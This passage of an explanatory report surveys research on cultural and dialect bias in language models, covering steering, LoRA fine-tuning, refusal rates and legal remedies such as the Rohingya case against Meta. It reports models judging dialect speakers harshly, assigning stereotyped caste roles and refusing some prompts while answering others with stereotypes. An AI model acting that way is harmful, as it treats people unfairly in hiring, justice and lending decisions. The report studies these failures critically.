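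Even so, the largest models recognised far more than they could recall. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 picked the right name 95% of the time but produced it only 43% of the time. A system that looks up possible answers and shows them to the model could use this partial knowledge. Asking in both English and the culture's own language also helped. Counting a question as answered if the model succeeded in either language raised the success rate by 8 percentage points over the better language alone, though a user would still have to work out which answer was right.

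The language of the question may matter because models don't transfer facts equally well between languages. Zhang et al. (2025) studied four non-English-speaking cultures and found that models transferred cultural knowledge in both directions between English and other well-documented languages. For less documented languages, they transferred knowledge mostly into English. Someone who asks in one of these languages may therefore not get an answer the model could give in English.

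Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, place the problem earlier in the computation. They trained language models, called decoders, to describe another model's activations in words. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the decoder described Japanese snacks at layers 10 to 14. Korea appeared at layer 18, and Llama eventually answered with *hotteok*, a Korean pancake.

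The right culture tended to appear later for less documented countries. On everyday questions, it first appeared at an average of layer 12.8 out of 32 for China and 13.2 for the United States, but 18.4 for Azerbaijan and 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, the decoder often output a neighbouring country, a wider region or a default (Japan for Llama, the United States for Gemma). For Algeria, the most common errors were Japan, North Africa, France and Morocco.

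The decoders may cause some of these errors. A decoder is a language model with its own defaults, and it might name Japan whenever an activation contains little usable information. Yu and colleagues checked that the decoders were using the activations, but they acknowledge that the method needs more testing.

CultureScope, an earlier version of this work, measured how entangled a model's representation of one culture was with its representation of a dominant one. According to Chelombitko and colleagues, it found that less documented cultures were less susceptible to this entanglement because the models had learned less about them. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model has learned little about a culture, in which case separating the representations would achieve little until the model had more data to learn from.

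Suppression and entanglement can both occur in the same model. It might first mix up an Algerian custom with Moroccan ones in its middle layers, then fail to produce the custom's name even after identifying the right country. The two studies also used different material. Scholars have catalogued the gods of the ten traditions for generations, but people have written much less about school lunches in Algeria. A model could therefore have plenty of hidden knowledge about mythology but very little knowledge, hidden or not, about those lunches.

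Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied six cultures and found a distinct group of neurons for each, mostly in the upper layers. They could change each group largely without affecting the others. This separation is compatible with entanglement, because the confusion between neighbours in *CulTrace* appears in earlier layers and often clears up in later ones.

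The disagreement affects which repair to try. Yu and colleagues suggest intervening in the middle layers, where the model selects a culture. Chelombitko and colleagues favour repairs close to the output, and argue that training on more text from less documented cultures can't directly help with most failures. Their evidence doesn't justify that argument, because more text could well teach a model to recall names it now only recognises. They also left out sub-Saharan African, Native American, Polynesian and Australian traditions, where absent knowledge may be a bigger part of the problem.

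### Steering values

Values pose a different problem from facts, because a model can usually argue for either side of a question about religion or authority. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tested whether steering could bring three small open models closer to survey results from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The study turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about how important religion is became a dilemma about whether a company should replace religious holidays with ones that staff choose. The steering vectors came from the difference between activations for the two options.

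Steering combined with a description of the country brought all three models closer to the survey results, on average, than either method did alone. But the researchers couldn't move one set of values without moving another. They used the two axes of the world values map and calculated

E = |shift along the other axis| / |shift along the intended axis|.

A vector that moved a model only along its intended axis would score 0. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.81, so a shift of one unit along the intended axis came with about three quarters of a unit along the other. A developer who steered a model to take religion more seriously would therefore probably also make it less accepting of homosexuality, which belongs to the self-expression axis. The two axes are also correlated in human surveys (0.474 between countries), so some of this coupling is realistic, but the coupling makes the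 method a poor fit for a devout user who is socially liberal.

Steering also made the models somewhat worse at other things. With the vector and the country description together, Gemma 3's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 60.8% to 53.0%. The description alone accounted for more than half of that drop. Qwen 3 lost 3 points and Llama 3.2 lost about 2. Dang and colleagues call the loss moderate. But if a company steered its model only for users in Vietnam, the model's values would be closer to Vietnamese survey answers, and those users would get a less accurate assistant than other users. The lower accuracy would be a quality-of-service harm.

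### Who can use these methods

Steering requires access to a model's activations. The bank in Nairobi could therefore steer an open model on its own computers, but not one it reaches through another company's servers, unless that company offered the option. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't steer it. The steering experiments described here used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show how well the method works on the much larger commercial models that most people use.

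Whoever builds the vector decides what counts as the culture. If most of the statements about Indian weddings describe upper-caste families, a vector for India will push stories further towards those families. Khanuja and colleagues say their method could work for any group with enough data, which would include Dalits, but somebody would have to collect that data. They also warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, and recommend involving the communities concerned.

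A company without access to the model's activations can still get a rough idea of whether knowledge is hidden or absent. The bank could ask its chatbot about a Kenyan savings custom in English and in Swahili, with and without naming Kenya, and then as a multiple-choice question with plausible wrong answers. If the model does better than chance on some of these versions, a better prompt may help. If it fails on all of them, the bank probably needs to supply the information itself. Someone who knows the custom well would have to mark the answers.

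## Can further training remove the bias?

Instructions and steering don't change a model's weights, so someone has to apply them every time the model runs. Further training does change the weights. If the bank in Nairobi fine-tuned an open model on good answers about Kenyan family finances, the bank wouldn't have to mention Kenya in every conversation, and the training could also teach the model new facts. It is harder to predict how the model would then handle groups, questions and languages that the training left out.

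### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which is expensive when there are billions of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows. Their product has the same shape as W. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength.

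If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A hold 64,000 each, so the engineer trains 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The engineer can save them as a small file called an adapter, load it for some users and not others, and delete it if the answers get worse. Training an adapter takes little computing, but somebody still has to find good examples to train it on.

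*CultureLLM* (2024) was an early use of this kind of training for culture. It took questions from the World Values Survey, along with the answers that people from a given culture had chosen. It then generated new wordings of each question, kept the answers the same, and fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each culture, such as Arabic or Turkish. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that these versions did better at tasks such as detecting offensive language.

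Rewording a question produces more training examples but no new information about the culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on survey answers helps models classify offensive text but tends to make their behaviour for different cultures more alike.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

Czolgowski and Iyasele used LoRA to help the people a model represented worst. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, which gave 63 groups large enough to study. They then told Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to answer as a member of each group and rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in the person's life. Real answers averaged 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. Qwen, the Chinese model, matched China worst because it mostly answered 7 or 8 even for Chinese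 people.

The researchers fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen, each on the five groups it had matched worst. Bielik's five were all American, and four of them were under 50. The training data consisted of 1,180 pairs, each combining a survey question with a group's most common answer, and left out everything about religion. Training took less than 14 minutes on one chip. Afterwards, Bielik's answers about God were closer to those of all five groups, and the average Wasserstein distance, which measures the mismatch, fell by 16.8%.

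But the match got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. After training, the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over. The worst had a distance of 0.439, compared with 0.365 for the worst-matched American target before training. The table shows Bielik's average distances, with the "after" column and the bottom row calculated from the published results.

| | Before | After |
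|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| All 63 groups | 0.232 | 0.245 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele say that the training redistributed the bias, which is slightly generous because the average mismatch over all 63 groups rose. Bielik's answers generally moved up the scale, closer to religious populations and further from a secular one. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched countries shrank from 0.115 to 0.060, but mostly because the match with China, which had been good, got worse. Reporting only that gap could therefore make the result look like progress.

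The researchers attribute this to LoRA applying its correction to everybody alike. LoRA doesn't have to work that way. For an input x, the adapter adds a multiple of B × A × x, so it can change the answers to American prompts more than the answers to Chinese ones. But Bielik's training examples were all American, so nothing in the training discouraged changes for other groups. A developer could include examples from those groups or add a penalty for harming them:

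total loss = loss on the target groups + λ × harm to other groups,

where λ sets how much the other groups count. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose a penalty of this kind but haven't tested it. Loading the adapter only for Americans would also protect Chinese users, if the developer knew who was who.

This small study tested one survey question, in one wording, on fairly small models, so it can't show how common the problem is. Qwen's training also failed at its intended goal, since the match got worse for four of its five Chinese target groups. The researchers suggest that Qwen was too small or that its earlier safety training interfered, but they tested neither explanation.

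The paper also argues that Bielik learned how Americans tend to answer surveys. One reason to doubt this is that, of the twelve American groups left out of the training, six improved and six got worse. A general drift towards higher numbers would explain the results about as well. The study does show how an average can hide damage. The average change across the 58 groups that Bielik wasn't trained on was not statistically significant, even though most Chinese groups got worse.

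### Prejudice against a dialect

Training can also miss a bias because nobody included examples of it. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise method from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models tweets in African American English or in standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which words the models expected next in a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be". Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning. For a word such as "lazy", the score for these pairs is the average of

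log [P(word after the African American English version) / P(word after the standard version)].

If the probability of "lazy" is 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the log ratio is about 0.69. A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference.

The twelve models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in Americans' views of African Americans since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist.

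In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These figures show that dialect can influence a model's decision, but they don't measure how many people have been harmed, because no real court decides cases this way.

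Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the five words each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt only uses the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the covert ones hardly changed. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. But the researchers plausibly suggest that the covert stereotypes persisted because common feedback datasets had no examples that taught models to treat the two dialects equally. Feedback may even add to the bias, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that the reward models used in preference training are biased against African American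 English.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem in another language. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a dialect writer and a standard German writer, then recommended one for a job as a psychiatrist and the other as a farmworker. In roughly 95% of decisions of this kind, GPT-5 Mini followed the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family in 39 of the 40 decision comparisons with a significant difference. Text with random errors generally produced less bias than dialect did, so the models weren't just reacting to unusual spelling.

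Models were usually more biased when the prompt named the dialect than when it only contained text in that dialect. Bui and colleagues present this as the opposite of the earlier American result from Hofmann and colleagues, but the prompts in that earlier study named a race, not a dialect. Developers have trained models to treat race carefully and have probably given dialects much less attention, so both results could come from the same kind of training.

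In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, for bias against African American English. The models rated paired tweets for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Bias was generally larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek, the average effect rose by 52%. A hiring tool that ranks applicants against one another could therefore be more biased than a test of one applicant at a time suggests.

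Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by using LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the effect shrank for about half the traits. When it compared them side by side, which the training had not covered, the effect shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper gives conflicting lists of the traits that improved, so the details are unreliable.

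The measure itself also complicates the result. Kondapally and colleagues used

d = average difference between the two scores / standard deviation of the differences.

If the differences average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, then d, the average divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. If training reduces the average to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.25, d rises to 0.8 even though the average difference has halved. Some of the traits that seemed to get worse may therefore have improved. To settle this, the researchers would need to publish the average differences before and after training.

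### Refusals and stereotyped answers

A model can also appear less biased because it declines to answer. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, investigated this in seven models with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of identity, including caste, race and gender. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. Some of their seven tasks were obvious tests of bias, such as choosing which of two people should eat with the village elders. Others were less direct, such as filling a blank or completing a sentence. Their stereotype score leaves out refusals:

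score = stereotyped answers / all answers.

The table gives this score as a percentage for four of the models. For the last column, the model had to assign one of two people to a higher-status role and the other to a lower-status role.

| | Choosing a person | Filling a blank | Completing a sentence | Assigning roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 99% | 87% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
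| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models resist stereotypes in obvious tests but leaves the stereotypes intact elsewhere. Their results only partly support this. Four of the seven models scored higher for stereotyping on the most obvious tasks than on the least direct ones, the reverse of what the conclusion predicts. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 85% on the two most obvious tasks and 47% on the four least direct.

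When asked to choose a person, the seven models refused 16% of prompts on average, and about 98% of the choices they did make were stereotyped. At those rates, a model asked 100 times to choose between a Brahmin and a member of the Chamar caste, a Dalit community, would refuse 16 times and favour the Brahmin in about 82 of the other 84. The refusals would prevent some biased decisions but would not make the rest fairer. A company that needs a decision would probably also rewrite the prompt until the model stopped refusing.

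The 98% may be too high. GPT-5.4-mini's perfect score is based on 1,227 of the task's 2,478 prompts, and the model refused fewer than half of the other 1,251. Presumably the scoring program excluded the remaining answers as off-topic or couldn't interpret them. If some of those answers favoured the less privileged person, the true figure would be lower.

In fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste, safety training led the models to refuse only 8.7% of those with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", and 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". Nearly all the answers they gave followed the stereotype, with Brahmins as pure and Chamars as polluted.

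The average stereotype score across all tasks was 73% for caste and 61% for race. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers work hardest on the biases that existing tests cover, and they count seven published tests for race but only one for caste. The evidence for this is modest because the margins of error overlap and Kimi K2 scored higher for race than for caste, although they claim that no model reversed the pattern.

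Some of the tasks also don't distinguish prejudice from knowledge of it. The blank-filling prompts ask for the most logical choice, and the role task instructs the model to follow "common societal perceptions". A historian of caste might give the same answers while rejecting the ideology behind them. This objection doesn't apply to the question about the elders, which asks who should be invited.

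*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining the main model. As the main model writes, a second model, trained on principles from India's constitution, checks the most likely next words. It compares each word's probability after the original prompt and after an altered one, for instance with "violent" changed to "peaceful", and picks the word whose probability changes least. The paper reports that this reduced bias by up to 26 percentage points.

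But their test has the same weakness as the blank-filling task. It removes a community's name from a news report and counts the model as biased if it correctly restores the name. In one example, the uncorrected model wrote about a Dalit candidate who faced discrimination in an election, and the "fair" version turned the candidate into a teacher. A Dalit reader might well see that as erasure, much like Gemini deleting "Dalit" from a researcher's email.

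### Does safety training carry over between languages?

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a correction may not help people who use other languages. In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) cites two studies that support this. Shen and colleagues found that models give unsafe answers far more often in languages with little training data, and that human feedback in languages with more data did little to improve safety in the others. Ning and colleagues also found that safety-trained models do worse in languages with less data. Both studies concern unsafe answers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about cultural bias.

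Bhatnagar tested stereotypes about caste, religion and region more directly, using prompts in English, four Indian languages and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For six open models, the measure was how much more natural a model found the stereotyped ending of a sentence than the opposite one. A higher number means more bias:

| Bengali | Hindi | English | Marathi | Tamil | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
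| 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.30 |

Bhatnagar compares the same prompts across languages and concludes that English prompts produce significantly less bias than the others. But the English average is higher than the averages for three of the other five languages, and the overall effect of language was very small. The six models also include GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 without any safety training, so the differences can't show how well such training carries over to other languages. None of these studies measured caste bias in several languages before and after the same model received safety training in English, which would be a better experiment.

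Other effects of training do carry over between languages, as Ryan and colleagues found with reading comprehension. But learning to avoid a stereotype may depend more on local words. A model that has learned to handle the English word "Dalit" carefully could still fail to recognize a Tamil insult that never appeared in its training data.

### The case for retraining

The best argument for retraining is that its failures mostly come from developers' choice of training data, which they can change. Bielik's results for Chinese people got worse after training on data that included no examples about them, and Llama's training covered only rating tweets one at a time. LoRA needs so little compute that a developer can train an adapter, find out whom it harmed, add examples and try again the same day.

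Training can also change more than whether a model answers. When assigning roles, GPT-5.4-mini gave the less privileged person the lower-status job 7% of the time, while Kimi K2 did so 98% of the time. This was one of the indirect tasks, on which stereotypes are expected to survive safety training. The two models differ in many ways, and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers, including its own. Even so, the 91-percentage-point gap suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal.

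Some projects have reduced bias without making the model worse at other things. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Saffron Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on principles gathered from the public. It showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1% of the original model's. Dang and colleagues had a worse result with steering, which lowered the general scores of all three of their models. But BBQ is an obvious test of bias, and Kumar and colleagues warn that such tests can make a model look less biased than it is.

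Another project, OpinionGPT, trained eleven adapters on one Llama model, each for a different perspective, such as a region, an age group or a political view. Users choose which one they want. Separate adapters avoid the problem Bielik had, because training one doesn't change the others. They are better suited to comparing opinions than to screening job applicants, where the employer would have to decide which perspective to use to assess each applicant.

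Retraining can also overcorrect. GPT-5.4-mini's 7% means that the more privileged person nearly always got the lower-status job, a result further from an even split than Claude Haiku's 48%. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jiafu An and colleagues in which newer models that assessed CVs had begun to favour groups that earlier models had disadvantaged. An employer that wanted equal treatment would have to correct the model again.

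Retraining can reduce particular biases, but no study discussed here shows that it removed one across different tasks, groups and languages. The bank in Nairobi could test its own adapter for remaining bias. It could leave one community's examples out of the training and see whether answers for that community got worse, assess loan applicants side by side as well as one at a time, and repeat the questions in Swahili. It should count refusals separately, because a customer whose question goes unanswered hasn't been treated fairly either.

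## What can be done for people already harmed?

The city that corrected its rent tool still owed a remedy to the 250 households the tool had wrongly refused in its first year. It could at least find them because it had their applications on file, but most people harmed by cultural bias leave no such record.

### Why so few people can claim

A job applicant whose dialect lowered their score gets the same rejection email as everyone else, and so doesn't know to complain. Those who do find out have often lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a voice assistant wastes $5 worth of time for each of two million speakers of a dialect, they lose $10 million in total, but few would sue over $5. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many, if a judge agrees that their cases have enough in common.

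It is also hard to prove that bias caused a particular rejection. Suppose a fair screening tool would have rejected 60 qualified applicants from one community for lack of places, and a biased tool rejects those 60 and 40 more. If nobody can tell which 40 were rejected because of the bias, each of the 100 can show only a 40% chance of being among them, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. All 100 could lose their cases, even though 40 of them were harmed by the bias. A court could instead award each person 40% of full damages. Some American courts award proportional damages in this way when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, but this is an exception to the usual rule.

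Some losses are shared by a group. The Indians who wrote blander descriptions of Diwali with GPT-4o's suggestions finished faster and may have been satisfied. If many people write this way for years, Indian English could lose some of its detail, but a court would look for a claimant who was personally harmed.

### An audit that led to repairs

Public pressure can get a system repaired without a lawsuit. The best-documented case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It concerned skin colour and gender, not culture, and the products it tested are long out of date, but it is one of the few audits with measurements from before and after the repairs.

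Buolamwini and Gebru had programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii guess the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The table shows how often each program was wrong.

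| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and hardly changed, so the gap closed because the programs improved for the people they had served worst.

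Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program was wrong about 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was wrong about 22.5%. This suggests that naming companies leads them to improve, but nobody had tested these two in 2017, so they may also have been improving. Naming several competitors together probably helped, since none would want to be the last to respond.

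The improvement was narrow. Both audits used the same photographs and task, and in 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many face-matching programs still produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When IBM tried to build more diverse data, it also gave other people a grievance by using photographs of them from Flickr without asking.

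Making the programs more accurate did not compensate the people they had already misjudged. Probably no one could have listed those people, because the companies sold the programs to other developers, who built them into their own products.

### The Rohingya and Facebook

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from western Myanmar. In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 of them out of the country. The US government has called the campaign genocide. Many people in Myanmar used the internet almost entirely through Facebook, where many posts described the Rohingya as animals or called for their deaths.

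Facebook had few reviewers who could read those posts. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Reviewers in Manila who didn't know the language said so and left the decision to Facebook.

Software did little to fill the gap. Facebook admitted that its systems had trouble with Burmese script because of how fonts display it. Many people in Myanmar used a font system called Zawgyi, which allows several ways of typing the same word, so a program searching for a slur has to recognise several strings of characters. Facebook's translation tool translated a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, but Reuters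 found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images on the site in August 2018.

The shortage of reviewers would not have been expensive to fix. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* quotes a researcher's later estimate that Myanmar had 99 reviewers for 20 million users. That is one for every 202,000 users, compared with a global average of one for every 115,000. Matching that average would have taken about 75 more people. Reuters reports pay of $850 to $1,000 a month for reviewers in Kuala Lumpur. At that rate, the additional wages would have been less than $1 million a year, though wages are only part of the cost.

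Facebook had also been warned. Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) lists warnings from activists and researchers in every year from 2013 to 2017. Some of these compared Facebook to the radio stations that helped incite the Rwandan genocide. One Rohingya teacher said he had reported hateful posts more than 100 times without result. In 2018 a Facebook executive told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

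Weak moderation in Burmese was only part of the problem. Amnesty International argues that even well-staffed moderation would probably not have been enough, because Facebook's algorithms promoted the posts that got the most reactions, and hateful posts got many. A 2016 internal Facebook study found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook's recommendations. Facebook used the same algorithms in countries whose languages it handled well, so cultural bias explains only some of the harm. Soldiers and civilians carried out the killings, and no court has decided how much Facebook contributed to them.

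### What the courts have decided

In December 2021, Rohingya refugees began legal action against Meta, Facebook's owner, in the United States and Britain. The American plaintiffs sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a large group of victims. A district judge dismissed their case because they had missed a two-year deadline.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal court in San Francisco, and lost again for a different reason. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, three judges ruled on 28 April 2026 that Section 230 protects Meta. This 1996 law stops American courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users post. The judges were bound by earlier rulings and held that recommending posts to users is part of publishing. They also refused to apply Myanmar's law. The plaintiffs' own expert could find no case in Myanmar about a social media company, so victims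 from a country with little relevant law had to rely on American law.

The Ninth Circuit never properly considered the argument that concerned language most directly. The plaintiffs alleged that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but could report a post only in English. (Amnesty International dates the Burmese version of Facebook to 2015, so this may describe the early years better than 2017.) In 2025, after hearing the Rohingya case, the court ruled in a case against Twitter that Section 230 doesn't necessarily block claims about faulty reporting tools. But the Rohingya plaintiffs had mentioned the English-only tool just once in their opening brief, and the court held that they had given up the argument, though another group could still raise it.

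All three judges said the court should reconsider how widely it applies Section 230. In May the plaintiffs asked for a new hearing before 11 judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request in June, as Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports.

Goldman (2026), a law professor who supports a broad reading of Section 230, doubts in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that a win on Section 230 would save the case. Goldman notes that the judges never reviewed the ruling on the deadline, so the claim would still be too late unless a court reversed that ruling too. The deadline shows how hard it is to sue over an algorithm. The plaintiffs sued about two months after a whistleblower's leaked documents, including Facebook's own studies of its recommendations,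 reached Congress. Refugees in a camp could hardly have obtained those studies earlier. But newspapers had reported Facebook's failures in Myanmar in 2018, so a judge could reasonably think the plaintiffs knew enough to sue by 2020.

Section 230 may protect companies less in other cases. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to let Meta appeal early against a ruling that Section 230 did not cover some of the claims in a case about harm to children. Plaintiffs who get past the first stage therefore have a better chance of seeing the company's internal evidence.

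In Britain, lawyers for the Rohingya sent a formal letter in June 2022 setting out the claim they expected to bring, according to the press release *Facebook accused of enabling the Rohingya genocide ahead of formal court proceedings* (2022).

Refugees also asked Meta directly for $1 million to pay for education in the camps in Bangladesh. Common Dreams (2025) reports that Meta refused. The request was less than 0.001% of Meta's 2023 revenue of $134 billion, which Common Dreams mislabels as "profits". Amnesty International objects that the refugees were asking for a remedy, not charity.

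In 2025, Amnesty International and two other groups asked the US financial regulator to investigate whether Meta misled investors about the risks in Myanmar. An investigation could lead to a large fine and an official finding about what Meta knew, but the legal wrong would be the one done to Meta's shareholders.

### Does discrimination law cover caste and dialect?

Section 230 concerns what users post, so it's less likely to protect an employer or landlord that uses a biased tool. People who lose a job or a flat because of one can use discrimination law if it covers the characteristic that counted against them.

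American federal law bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but doesn't mention caste. Seattle added caste to its own law in 2023. California's legislature voted to do the same that year, but the governor vetoed the bill, saying existing law already covered caste discrimination. In Britain, an appeal tribunal held in 2014 that caste can sometimes count as part of a person's ethnic origins. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste, and a 1989 law punishes people who deliberately humiliate Dalits in public, but India has no general law against caste discrimination by private employers. These laws don't fit ChatGPT's change to Dhiraj Singha's surname very well, because ChatGPT did not intend to humiliate him and did not itself decide on the fellowship.

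Claims about dialect are even harder to win. American regulators say an employer may reject someone for a foreign accent only if it seriously interferes with the job. But a speaker of African American English would usually have to argue that bias against the dialect is bias against Black people. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a Black woman who lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks. It held that the law protects characteristics people can't change, not cultural practices. An employer could argue that a way of writing is also a cultural practice.

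A claimant may not need to prove intent. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that excludes one group much more often than another can be unlawful unless the employer shows that the job requires it. American regulators use a rough test:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group.

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. This helps rejected applicants because statistics for the whole group count as evidence. But somebody has to obtain the employer's figures, and employers rarely record caste or dialect. Since an executive order in April 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing cases based on such statistics, which leaves those cases to private plaintiffs and the states.

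### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the victim, so an organisation could complain about a pattern that no single applicant would notice. The authority can investigate and order changes, but the Act doesn't give the complainant compensation.

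When a "high-risk" system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to have the organisation that made the decision explain the system's role and the main reasons for the result. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and public benefits, so the right would help someone turned down by a rent tool. It wouldn't help Singha, because a chatbot that edits letters isn't on the list. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay most of them until December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same definition of high risk, so it may be delayed too.

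An explanation also has limits as a remedy. If a refusal states that the household has two dependants, a family that also supports a nephew could see the mistake at once. An explanation based on fifty weak signals in the applicant's writing would be much harder to contest, even if those signals were all features of one dialect.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but only for injury, damage to property and lost data. Their preamble states that discrimination by itself doesn't create liability under the rules, so people seeking compensation for it need a different law.

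### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition while misleading customers about the feature. Everalbum had to delete the models it had trained on those pictures. The aim is to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it shouldn't have used.

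In 2023, the FTC alleged that facial recognition in Rite Aid's pharmacies had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete the pictures it had collected and any models built from them. Customers whom staff had followed, searched or accused received no money from the settlement.

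Deletion can punish a company and protect future customers, but it is of limited use against cultural bias. The FTC needs evidence of deception or unfair treatment, and a lawfully collected dataset that is 90% English involves neither. A deletion order can't remove copies of a published model that other people have downloaded. Deletion could also make things worse for a small language community if the deleted model was the only one that handled its language.

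### Algorithmic reparation

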